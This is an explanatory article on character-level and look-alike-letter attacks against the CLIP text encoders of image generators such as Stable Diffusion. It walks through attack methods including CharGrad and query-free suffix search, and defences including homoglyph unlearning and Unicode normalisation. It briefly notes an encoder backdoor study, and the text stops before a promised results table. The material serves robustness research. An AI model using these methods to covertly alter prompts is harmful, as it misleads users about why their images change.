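# Character-level adversarial attacks on the text encoders of text-to-image models

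## How a prompt becomes an image, and how a changed character can alter it

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a separate network generates the picture using those vectors, without handling the letters themselves. Stable Diffusion 1.x, the open model used in much of the research on this subject, uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it to give a picture and its matching caption similar vectors.

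A character-level attack exploits how the encoder handles spelling. The attacker inserts, deletes or replaces a few characters and keeps the edit that changes the model's output most. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used an attack that changed the caption "A woman posing for the camera standing on skis." to "A woma6n posing for the camera standing on >kis.", and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a lizard. Most people would read the second caption as the first with two typing errors.

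To see how two characters can do that, we can follow one prompt from text to image: "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky."

### From characters to tokens

The example prompt has 43 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's ID number in a fixed vocabulary. The encoder receives only these IDs, in order. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, according to *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). The tokenizer converts everything to lower case and also gives punctuation marks IDs.

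The vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which the developers run once on a large body of text before training the encoder. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often into a new unit, then counts again, repeating this tens of thousands of times. For example, it might merge "b" and "a" into "ba", and later "ba" and "ll" into "ball". To tokenize a new prompt, the program applies the same merges in the order it learned them until none fits, which leaves common words whole and rare strings split into several tokens.

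So the example prompt should yield eleven tokens, ten words and a full stop. If the typist writes "bsll" instead of "ball", the merges that built "ball" no longer apply, because they needed an "a" after the "b". The tokenizer falls back on shorter units, perhaps "bs" and "ll", though the real split depends on CLIP's list of merges. Although a human reader sees three of the four letters in the right place, the encoder gets two ID numbers with no relation to the ID of "ball", since an ID is just a row number in a table.

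A tokenizer can split even a correctly spelled word oddly. *ZeroCap* (2021), which describes a system for captioning pictures, reports that the tokenizer of its language model, which is different from CLIP's, split "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra". The system built its captions one token at a time, passed over "zeb", and described zebras as striped animals.

Some edits don't change the encoder's input. For example, "Ball" and "ball" give identical tokens because the prompt is converted to lower case. Replacing the "a" in "ball" with a homoglyph, such as the Cyrillic "а", does change the tokens, even though the word looks the same.

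### Two outputs of one encoder

The tokenizer puts a start token before the prompt and an end token after it, then adds filler tokens to reach 77, the most that CLIP accepts. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* that Stable Diffusion uses more end tokens as the filler. By the count above, the example prompt takes up 13 places and leaves 64 for filler.

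Each position gets a starting vector from a lookup table. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update each vector with a weighted blend of the others, a process called attention. In CLIP's text encoder, a vector can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so, as *ReFACT* (2023) points out, only the end token can gather information from the whole prompt.

Because attention runs one way, misspelling a word as "bsll" leaves the vectors for the earlier words "a" and "red" unchanged. The vectors from "bsll" onward can all change, including those for correctly spelled words such as "grass" and "sky". If the misspelling takes up an extra token, the rest of the prompt also moves one position later.

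Papers use "text embedding" for two different outputs of this process, and the difference matters when reading the attack studies.

The pooled embedding is a single vector. CLIP takes the vector at the end token, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$e = W_t \, h_{\text{end}}$$

CLIP's training compared only this vector, $e$, with pictures. Over about 400 million image-caption pairs, it pushed $e$ towards the embedding of the matching picture and away from those of the others.

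The image generator takes as input the token sequence, the full set of 77 vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, each vector is 768 numbers long, for a total of 59,136 numbers. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* states that the "non-pooled output" of the text encoder goes into the image network. SDXL, a later and larger model, uses token vectors from two CLIP-type encoders and the pooled embedding of the larger encoder.

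An attacker can target either the full sequence of 77 vectors or the single vector for the whole text. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) flattens all 77 vectors into one long vector and targets that. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the encoder as a function that returns one vector per text, but they judge their attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by pictures that the generator makes from the sequence. It is not obvious that changing the single vector should also change the sequence.

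Still, there are decent reasons to expect it. The pooled embedding is a fixed function of the end-token vector, so it can change only if that vector changes. The end-token vector also seems to largely determine the image. When Ding and colleagues set the generator's attention to every word token to zero, leaving only the start and end tokens, the images did not get worse. They also applied an approximate inverse of $W_t$ to the CLIP embedding of a photograph to get a substitute end-token vector. When they copied this vector into every place after the start token, Stable Diffusion produced variations of the photograph without any retraining. Because of padding, end tokens fill 65 of the 77 places in the example prompt, which makes these results less surprising.

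However, an edit could change the vectors of individual words while barely changing the end token's vector. A search that measures only the pooled embedding would underrate or miss such an edit. Finding out what any edit does to the picture requires generating images.

Image search is a simpler case because it uses only the pooled embedding of the text. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries against roughly a million video frames and compared the rankings before and after altering the queries. They made everyday edits rather than searching for the most damaging ones, as an attacker would. Typing errors and punctuation changes affected the rankings less than paraphrases did, but even a full stop at the end of a query altered the results. They also measured brittleness, which is the change in ranking divided by the distance the query's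 embedding moved. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits such as punctuation, which moved the embedding very little but changed the ranking disproportionately.

### From vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It starts with random noise in a compressed representation that has an eighth of the image's width and height. A network called the U-Net removes some of the noise at each of a few dozen steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

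The prompt enters at every step, through layers of cross-attention. Write $z$ for the features of the half-finished image and $\tau$ for the sequence of token vectors. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q=W_Q z,\quad K=W_K\tau,\quad V=W_V\tau$$

Each location in the image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token supplies a key and a value. The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each query fits each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one for each location. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. The weight on the vector for "ball" might be high where a ball is taking shape. If a changed character replaces that vector with the vectors for "bs" and "ll" and also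 alters the end tokens, the same location receives values that were rarely, if ever, paired with pictures of balls in training.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and generator of their text-to-image system together. Stable Diffusion instead uses a pretrained encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which stayed frozen while the generator was trained. Any weakness in how CLIP encodes misspelled words therefore affects the generator directly. Because the encoder is separate, a defender can also replace it with a more robust one without retraining the generator, provided the new encoder produces nearly the same vectors for correctly spelled prompts.

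### The attack as a search problem

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how much an attacker has changed the text. The usual choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, illustrate it with the word "Hello":

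| From | To | Edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | Helo | delete an "l" | 1 |
| Hello | Hallo | replace "e" with "a" | 1 |
| Hello | Helloo | insert an "o" | 1 |
| Hello | Haloo | replace "e" with "a" and an "l" with "o" | 2 |

A computer finds the distance by recursion. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both begin with the same character, the distance is the same as between the two texts without their first characters. Otherwise, it is one plus the smallest distance that remains after deleting, inserting or replacing a character at the front.

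The measure counts character edits without accounting for meaning. "ball" is at distance 1 from the misspelling "bsll" and also from "bell", which is a different object. The measure also only roughly matches people's sense of a small slip. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "blal", is one of the most common typing errors but counts as 2.

With this in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let $S$ be the original prompt, $S'$ the altered one, $f$ the model under attack, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the output moves the way the attacker wants. Then the attacker looks for

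$$\max_{S'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(S')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S') \le k \quad \text{and} \quad S' \in \mathcal{C}(S)$$

$k$ is the attacker's budget, usually 1 or 2 in the strictest studies. The set $\mathcal{C}(S)$ contains the texts that satisfy any further constraints, such as allowing no new English words. The number of candidates grows exponentially with $k$, so practical attacks search without trying them all.

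Attacks on an encoder mostly define the loss through cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

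In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the output to change but does not care what it becomes, and so picks the $S'$ that minimizes $\cos(f(S), f(S'))$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) use this form against image generators. For image search they use a targeted form, in which they choose an unrelated text $T$, such as "This is an image of a pyramid", and maximize $\cos(f(S'), f(T))$, so that a misspelled query about something else retrieves pictures suited to $T$. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) uses "targeted" differently, for an attack that aims to erase one named object from the picture and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

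### What the attacker has access to

Attacks also differ in how much of the system the attacker can inspect or run. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights of the whole model, including the generator, and can calculate how each change in the input affects the image. The white-box attack in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, by Du, Li and colleagues, generates an image, passes it to a CLIP-based classifier, and traces the classifier's error back through the generator to the choice of words.

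A black-box attacker submits prompts and sees only the images that come back, as with a commercial service whose internals are secret. Such attacks can be slow. Zhuang and colleagues cite an earlier one that needed 10,000 queries to produce one adversarial prompt.

They used an encoder-only attack, which falls between the two. The attacker has a copy of the text encoder and never runs the generator during the search. Testing a candidate prompt then takes one pass through a fairly small network, whereas generating a picture would take dozens of passes through a large one. The attacker must know which encoder the generator uses and be able to get a copy. This is possible for Stable Diffusion because its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, is public. The attacker also has to assume that a large shift in the embedding means a large change in the picture, and can check this only by generating pictures afterwards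 and scoring them.

### Scoring the pictures

The usual score is CLIPScore, which uses the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a caption and an image. For an untargeted attack, the caption must be the original prompt rather than the misspelled one, because the score should measure whether the image still shows a red ball on green grass.

Studies report the score on different scales. For unaltered prompts, Zhuang and colleagues report an average of 0.277, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) report 31.50 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, apparently because they multiplied the score by 100. The two studies also used different captions, so scores are comparable only within a study. The score does not drop to zero when the image is wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues still found an average of 17.42 after attacks of four characters per caption, so the useful range is narrow and a loss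 of several points can mean a very different image.

One image per prompt is not enough to judge an attack, because the generator starts from random noise. A number called the seed determines that noise, and changing it changes the picture. A correctly spelled prompt will occasionally produce an image with no ball in it, and a misspelled one will sometimes produce the right image by chance. Zhuang and colleagues therefore generated ten images for each of 20 prompts and averaged the scores. Even without an attack, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.022, so a difference of 0.01 between two single pictures is almost no evidence of an effect. Their side-by-side pictures use the same seed for the original and altered prompts, so the starting noise can't explain the difference.

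A harder problem is that CLIP is used to score attacks on CLIP. Scoring against the original caption helps, because the misspelling is then not part of the scorer's input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also scored with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, rather than the encoders they had attacked. But CLIP models share weaknesses, which Tran and Rossetto review. On Winoground, a test that pairs two images with two captions made of the same words in different orders, CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance. They are also unreliable on negation, counting and spatial relations.

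For the example prompt, a picture of a green ball on red grass might therefore score nearly as well as the correct one, because it contains the same objects and colours. CLIPScore is probably good at detecting that a lizard has replaced the ball. It is likely to understate errors in colour, number and arrangement, so an attack that caused only such errors could look like a failure. Asking people to compare the pictures would catch these errors, but at greater expense.

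### Why characters and not words

Attackers can also replace whole words, as many studies of language models have done, but it is hard to tell whether such an attack has revealed a fault. Du and colleagues took a long description of a mountain that ended in "steep slopes and a peak" and replaced "peak" with "peafowl". The model then drew a peafowl instead of the mountain. Leaving out the mountain was a failure, since the prompt still described one, but the model was right to draw a peafowl because the new prompt included it.

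Hou and colleagues reported in 2023 that 56.5% of their word-swap attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite this figure in their 2024 paper as a reason to work with characters instead. The figure comes from attacks on language models, so the rate for image prompts may differ. Still, if more than half of the altered sentences mean something else, an attack's high success rate shows little about the model's robustness.

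Readers can usually tell which word a misspelling stands for, so if a prompt misspells "ball" and the picture has no ball, the model has clearly made a mistake. But changing one character can also produce a different word. If "ball" becomes "bell" and the model draws a bell, the attack has the same flaw as a word swap, because the model drew what the prompt described. A limit on the Levenshtein distance does not prevent this.

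## Look-alike letters from other alphabets

A look-alike letter changes the encoder's input without producing a visible misspelling such as "bsll". Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, has separate numbers for the Latin "o" (U+006F), the Cyrillic "о" (U+043E) and the Greek "ο" (U+03BF), although most fonts draw all three the same way. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains why with the example of the Latin capital B and the Greek capital Beta, which look alike but have different lower-case forms, "b" and "β". If they shared a number, a program could not convert them to lower case.

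People have little reason to trick an image generator by putting look-alike letters in their own prompts. The more plausible attacker runs a prompt-writing tool or prompt library and swaps a letter before the user copies the text.

### One character and the culture of its script

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues were the first to study how such characters affect generated pictures, in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023; first version posted in September 2022). They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator that also uses a CLIP text encoder. They used short prompts and usually swapped a letter in a word that carries no content, such as the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress".

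Replacing a letter in the prompt with a look-alike shifted DALL-E 2's images towards the culture associated with the look-alike's script. When a Greek capital Alpha replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine", the model drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four images looked like Athens. The Scandinavian "Å" produced small, colourful houses by the water. For "A photo of a flag", the model tended to draw American flags when every letter was Latin and Greek flags when an Alpha replaced the "A".

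Their picture examples cover more than a dozen scripts, including Armenian, Bengali, Cherokee, Tibetan and N'Ko, a West African script. Their measurements used five characters: the Greek "ο", the Cyrillic "о", the Arabic "ه", the Korean "ㅇ" and "ọ", an "o" with a dot below. The last is formally a Latin letter, used in Vietnamese and several African languages, but they treated it as African when testing Stable Diffusion 1.5.

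They wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other things that vary by culture, such as food and clothing. Each prompt had a slot, as in "A photo of a [ ] actress", which they either left empty or filled with one of the characters. They generated 100 pictures for each version, using the same seeds for both. Because the character was an extra word rather than a replacement for a letter, the other words stayed intact. However, this means they measured only the effect of an insertion that a reader would notice, and showed the invisible swaps only in example pictures.

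Their first score, Relative Bias, uses a CLIP model trained on different data from Stable Diffusion's encoder:

$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\cos(\tilde{x}_i,z_i)-\cos(x_i,z_i)}{\cos(x_i,z_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of a picture made without the character, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the embedding of one made with it, and $z_i$ is the embedding of the prompt with the culture named in the slot, such as "A photo of a Greek actress". A value of 50% means the character raised the similarity to the "Greek" prompt by half.

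The second score is easier to interpret. It is the share of pictures for which BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, answered "yes" when asked whether the people, building or scene showed the culture in question. The table gives this share for Stable Diffusion 1.5, first without the character and then with it.

| Character | People | Buildings | Food, clothing and other |
|---|---|---|---|
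| Greek ο | 0.8% → 9.8% | 6.9% → 54.5% | 8.9% → 43.3% |
| Cyrillic о | 0.5% → 1.3% | 0% → 10.5% | 1.9% → 8.9% |
| Arabic ه | 4.7% → 45.4% | 0% → 39.1% | 15.8% → 60% |
| Korean ㅇ | 0.8% → 67.7% | 0% → 3.4% | 21.8% → 55.7% |
| "African" ọ | 12.3% → 99.1% | 0.9% → 34.8% | 19.7% → 64.1% |

The drift is large but uneven. Only the Greek and Cyrillic letters would pass for a Latin "o" in most fonts, and they had the weakest effects on pictures of people. A careful reader could spot the other three, so the characters with the largest effects in the table are the least suited to a hidden attack. The Greek letter still had a strong effect on pictures of buildings.

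The results also depend on which culture the researchers looked for. In DALL-E 2, the same "ọ" produced Vietnamese features, and the researchers scored those pictures against "Vietnamese". When they rescored the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures with the names of ten African countries, most gave the same pattern as "African", but "Egyptian", "South African" and "Algerian" gave low values. Long prompts weakened the drift, sometimes until it disappeared, and replacing two or three letters partly restored it. An explicit detail in the prompt, such as blond hair, could also override the drift.

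Struppek and colleagues use "bias" in a neutral sense and do not regard the behaviour as simply a fault. Users could add a letter from their own script to move the pictures away from the models' Western defaults. But a hidden letter swap in "A police mugshot of a man" changed the apparent ethnicity of the men shown, and someone who saw only the prompt and the results could not tell why.

### Tracing the drift to the text encoder

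A foreign letter can affect a Stable Diffusion picture only through the text encoder. The claim that the encoder's vectors already link script to culture still needed evidence, because the link could instead arise only when the generator processes those vectors.

Struppek and colleagues embedded single characters and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Characters from the same script landed close together. They then subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from that of a look-alike and added the difference to the embedding of the prompt "A man sitting at a table". The generated images shifted towards the culture associated with the look-alike's script, even though the prompt contained only Latin letters.

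They also ran a statistical test of association, called WEAT. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of Latin characters and a set $B$ of, say, Greek ones, it computes

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

A word's score is positive if its embedding lies closer to the Latin characters. The test compares the average score for Western words such as "American" and "Berlin" with the average for Greek words such as "Athens" and "Crete", and expresses the gap in standard deviations. For CLIP, the gap was 1.81 for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the African letters, all statistically significant.

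Cyrillic had the largest gap in this test but the smallest overall effect on the pictures. An association in the encoder therefore does not determine on its own how much the picture changes, and the generator's training presumably matters too.

A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, showed no significant association for any of the five scripts. Its embeddings do not match those that Stable Diffusion expects, so the researchers could not swap it in directly and instead tested AltDiffusion-m18, a generator of the same design that supports 18 languages. The drift mostly shrank but did not disappear. The Korean letter still raised the share of people whom BLIP-2 judged to look Korean from 0.3% to 24%, although Korean is one of the supported languages. AltDiffusion differs from Stable Diffusion in more than its languages, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment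 that changes only the encoder.

### Retraining the encoder on five look-alikes

Struppek and colleagues ran such an experiment in the form of a remedy, which they call homoglyph unlearning. They made two copies of CLIP's text encoder, froze one ($E$) as a teacher and trained the other ($E'$) to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z)\big)-\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z\in B_h}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\big)$$

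The first term keeps the new encoder's output close to the old one's for ordinary prompts, so that the generator can still use it. The second term pushes the embedding of an altered prompt towards the teacher's embedding of the original. Here $H$ is the list of five characters, and $z\oplus h$ is prompt $z$ with one Latin "o" replaced by the look-alike $h$. Each of the 500 steps used 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each look-alike, and training took about 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

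Attackers can also use the same teacher-student method. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting used it to plant a hidden response to a single character in an encoder. This is a different threat because the attacker must get victims to install the altered encoder.

The remedy removed nearly all of the drift. With the new encoder, BLIP-2 classified 13.9% of the pictures of people made with "ọ" as showing African appearance, compared with 11.6% of those made without it. For Korean, both figures were 0.8%. The largest remaining rise was for Greek buildings, from 3.7% to 8.3%. Because the generator had not changed, this result is also the best evidence that the encoder caused the drift.

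Performance dropped only slightly with the new text encoder. The FID score, which measures how much generated pictures differ as a group from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 17.05 to 17.22. When the researchers paired the encoder with CLIP's image encoder to classify photographs, accuracy fell from 69.82% to 68.66%.

The encoder had learned more than a fixed set of misspelled words, because the look-alike always replaced a letter inside a prompt in training but stood alone in a slot in testing. However, the tests covered the same five characters as the training. Testing a sixth, such as the Armenian "օ", would have shown whether the encoder had learned to discount odd characters in general or only to treat those five as an "o".

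This is the weakness of training on a fixed list. With $\ell$ as the error on an altered prompt $S'$ and $\theta$ as the encoder's weights, the two ways of training are

$$\text{fixed list:}\;\; \min_\theta \sum_{h\in H}\ell(\theta;\,S\oplus h) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_{S'}\;\ell(\theta;\,S')$$

The example prompt, "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky," has one "o", so the list of five replacements gives five altered versions, which stay the same throughout training. A single edit using any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard gives about 8,200 versions. Allowing any of the roughly 149,000 characters in Unicode 15 gives about 13 million.

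At each step, worst-case training attacks the current encoder and trains it on the most damaging edit found, without trying every possible edit. The training examples therefore change as the encoder improves. LEAF, a later method for CLIP text encoders, does this with misspellings. The repeated attacks add computation, and the encoder may stay weak against edits that they tend to miss.

A list is more reasonable for look-alikes than for typing errors, because a limited number of characters resemble an "o" and people can catalogue them in advance, whereas nobody can predict which misspellings of "ball" will do the most damage. However, five look-alikes for one letter cover only a small part of that catalogue.

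### CharGrad: choosing the look-alike automatically

Struppek and colleagues chose their characters by hand and mostly put them in words that contribute little to the image. Swapping a letter in an important word can change the image more. In one of their examples, replacing the "B" of "Ben" with a Cyrillic letter in the prompt "Big Ben in the rain" produced mushrooms in the wild instead of the clock tower.

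Kou, Pei and colleagues (2023) set out in *Character As Pixels* to find such swaps automatically and control what they change. In their main example, the attacker wants to alter the word "brown" so that the dogs in the picture are no longer brown but nothing else changes. Swaps chosen by trial and error either left a brown dog in the picture or changed something else, such as turning the lawn blue. Trying every Unicode character in every position would take far too many queries to an online service.

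Their method, CharGrad, is a black-box attack. To measure how visible a change is, they compared which pixels each pair of characters fills in standard greyscale images, then added up the differences over the whole prompt. To test for success, they used a CLIP-type model to score how well the picture matches the attacked word and how well it matches the rest of the prompt. The attack succeeds if the new picture matches the rest better, relative to the attacked word, than the original picture did. CharGrad uses three modules to search for a prompt that succeeds with as little pixel difference as possible.

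The Initializer first replaces the letters of "brown" with random characters, giving something like "βnoωx". This removes the brown dogs from the picture, but a reader would easily notice the change. The Initializer then restores the original letters one at a time, starting with the replacement that looks least like its original, and tests the picture after each step. When a restoration makes the attack fail, it goes back to the last prompt that worked.

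The Estimator improves the remaining replacements. With numerical inputs, an attacker can nudge a value slightly and see which way the result moves, which gives an estimate of the gradient. Letters have no such in-between values, and there is no natural sense in which "w" lies in the direction of "ŵ". Kou and colleagues therefore gave each swap a vector with the help of $T$, a separate language encoder such as BERT:

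$$\delta = T(S')+T(w')-T(S)-T(w)$$

$S$ and $w$ are the original prompt and attacked word, and $S'$ and $w'$ are the same texts after the swap. The vector records how far the swap shifts the encoder's representations of both. For each replaced letter, the Estimator tries five random alternatives, generates a picture for each and scores it. It uses the results to calculate an average direction, weighted towards the swaps that worked, and then picks the character from the whole pool whose vector is closest to that direction. Comparing vectors requires no pictures, so five queries can guide a choice among thousands of characters. The method assumes, without any guarantee, that swaps with similar effects on BERT will also have similar effects on the image generator.

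The Estimator and the Initializer alternate until the prompt stops changing. The Redistributor then applies the same amount of pixel difference to other letters of the word, in case that gives a better picture. In one example, where the target is "man", changing the "a" removed the man's head and disturbed his sitting position, whereas changing the "n" altered only his face. If the Redistributor finds a higher score, that score becomes the new threshold and the search begins again.

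Kou and colleagues tested CharGrad on Stable Diffusion with 1,000 captions from each of two collections, COCO and Flickr30k. They picked one noun, verb, adjective or adverb at random in each caption as the target. The rivals included LeapAttack, a word-replacement attack that they adapted to characters, and GreedyPert, which simply tries the closest look-alikes first until the attack passes. On COCO the results were:

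| Method | Pixel difference | Characters changed in the attacked word | Attack score per unit of pixel difference (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 523.35 | 78.8% | 0.182 |
| LeapAttack | 104.99 | 24.7% | 0.879 |
| GreedyPert | 53.29 | 61.7% | 0.372 |
| CharGrad | 71.22 | 17.1% | 4.049 |

CharGrad also needed fewer queries than LeapAttack at the same pass marks, and its advantage grew as the test got harder. Without the Redistributor, CharGrad averaged 92 queries and LeapAttack 112. With three rounds of it, the averages were 220 and 579.

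An experiment that disabled parts of the method suggests that choosing the order in which the Initializer restores letters, a simple step, does much to limit how many characters the method changes. When the Initializer restored letters in random order, the share of changed characters rose from 17.1% to 29.8%. Replacing the Estimator's weighted direction with a cruder average raised it only to 18.8%.

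GreedyPert beat CharGrad on both collections in pixel difference, Kou and colleagues' measure of visibility. CharGrad's large lead is in the last column, which is hard to interpret. That column averages each attack's score divided by its pixel difference, so a few nearly invisible swaps can raise the average a lot. The score is also similar to the quantity CharGrad is designed to increase.

On Flickr30k, CharGrad also changed an oddly small share of the characters in the attacked words, 11.5% on average. Changing one letter of "brown" changes 20% of the word, and one change amounts to 11.5% only in a word of nearly nine letters, so the average may include attacks that changed nothing.

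A CLIP-type score, rather than human viewers, determines whether the attack counts as successful, which is a limitation for an attack on colours. A search that covers a hundred or more pictures may also accept a prompt because one of them lacks a brown dog by chance.

### What looking alike guarantees

A perfect look-alike settles half of the argument about whether an attack is fair, because the reader still sees the intended word. If "ball" contains a Cyrillic "а", for example, it still looks like "ball". Even a typing error gives slightly less assurance, because the reader has to notice it and work out the intended word.

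The guarantee holds only for characters that look the same. The Unicode Consortium warns that confusability "cannot be an exact science", since two characters may match in one font and differ in another. A pixel difference calculated from one set of character images may therefore not match what the user sees in the text box containing the prompt.

Pixel difference is also a poor measure of how a change affects reading. Sixty slightly altered pixels may be invisible when spread over five letters, but the same number in one place can turn one letter into another. A limit on pixel difference therefore does not prevent new words. In the "man" example, CharGrad replaced the "n" with a "p", which makes "map". The Levenshtein distance ignores appearance, so it treats replacing an "o" with a Cyrillic "о" or with a "q" as equally large changes. Some look-alikes, such as "0" for "o", are on every keyboard,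 and a later study of human mistakes includes them among the errors people make.

An encoder does not necessarily fail when it receives an unfamiliar character code. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of how to disguise exam questions, found that popular language models often read a look-alike as the original letter. The researchers had to search for characters that the models did not recognise. They found some, including a version of the digit 7 that people can read easily. A model can evidently learn many of these equivalences from its training data, but not all.

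### What Unicode normalisation would undo

A developer could try to remove look-alikes with Unicode normalisation before the prompt reaches the tokenizer, though its main purpose is to make sure that a character with several possible encodings always ends up with the same one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions, two of which matter here. NFC merges exact equivalents, such as "Ç" as one character and "C" followed by a separate cedilla. NFKC also removes differences of style, such as special fonts, wide letters, superscripts and the joined "ﬁ".

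| Replacement for a Latin letter | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Wide "ａ" (U+FF41) | unchanged | a |
| Mathematical "𝖠" (U+1D5A0) | unchanged | A |
| Cyrillic "о" or Greek "ο" | unchanged | unchanged |
| "ọ" with a dot below | unchanged | unchanged |

Struppek and colleagues tried the first two on DALL-E 2, and NFKC would have undone both. It would not have changed the Greek and Cyrillic letters, which Unicode treats as separate characters from the Latin letters they resemble. NFKC can also destroy meaning, for example by turning a superscript into an ordinary digit, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text.

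Replacing a Cyrillic "о" with a Latin "o" requires a separate table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one for detecting fake names, such as "pаypаl" with a Cyrillic "а". A program converts the suspect name and the real name to "skeletons" and checks whether they match. Skeletons are meant only for this comparison, not as replacement text. For instance, the conversion changes the digit "1" to a lower-case "l", so the prompt "1 dog" would become "l dog".

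A smaller, hand-picked table avoids such accidents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, uses one for Cyrillic, Greek and stylised letters, then strips accents and invisible characters. Stripping accents would also turn "ọ" into "o". Cleaning the detector's input during use worked as a defence, but cleaning its training data was a mistake because it removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from. The benefit may not carry over in full to image generators, although the cleaning works the same way on any text.

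Struppek and colleagues point out that blocking or converting non-Latin characters prevents users from writing names and places that have no Latin spelling. A table that turns every Greek look-alike into a Latin letter would garble a prompt containing "Αθήνα", the Greek name for Athens. Converting letters only in words that mix alphabets would leave that name intact and still catch a Cyrillic "а" in "ball". However, it would miss the Greek Alpha in "Α city in bright sunshine", where it is the whole word.

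## Five extra characters chosen with the text encoder alone

The query-free attack that Zhuang, Zhang and Liu published in 2023 requires no images during its search, whereas CharGrad required a hundred or more to find one look-alike swap. The attacker uses only CLIP's text encoder to choose a string of up to five characters, adds it to the prompt, and then generates an image with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

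### Choosing the string

With $f$ as the text encoder, $S$ as the original prompt and $S+a$ as the same prompt with the string $a$ at the end, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{a}\;\cos\big(f(S),\,f(S+a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a|\le 5$$

This is the usual untargeted objective, which Charmer, a later search for one or two damaging typos, also uses.

Adding characters to the end of a prompt works, which is a little surprising because each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and the tokens before it. A string that follows the example prompt after a space therefore leaves the vectors for "red" and "ball" unchanged. It can change only its own vectors and those of the end tokens after it, so the attack's success fits Ding and colleagues' finding that the end tokens largely determine the picture.

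The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard form about 7.7 billion five-character strings, too many to try them all. Zhuang and colleagues therefore compared three ways to search.

Greedy search fills the five slots one at a time. It tries every character in a slot and keeps the one that lowers the similarity most before moving to the next. With 95 candidate characters, this takes only about 475 encoder runs, but the search never revisits an earlier choice.

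A genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete strings. In each round it makes new strings by changing characters at random or combining parts of old ones, then keeps those with the lowest similarity. It can therefore find characters that have a large effect only in combination.

Projected gradient descent uses the encoder's internal calculations. Characters have no in-between values, so the usual approach for text is to give each slot a set of weights over the candidate characters and feed the encoder the weighted blend. The gradient shows which weights to raise or lower. After each step, the method adjusts the weights so that they are non-negative and add up to one, which is the projection. At the end, it uses the weights to choose an actual character for each slot. This last step can lose some of the progress, because a blend of "q" and "$" has to be replaced with a single character.

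Only the gradient method needs to see inside the encoder. The other two need just its output.

### What the added characters did to the pictures

The table gives the average scores over Zhuang and colleagues' 20 prompts, with ten pictures for each.

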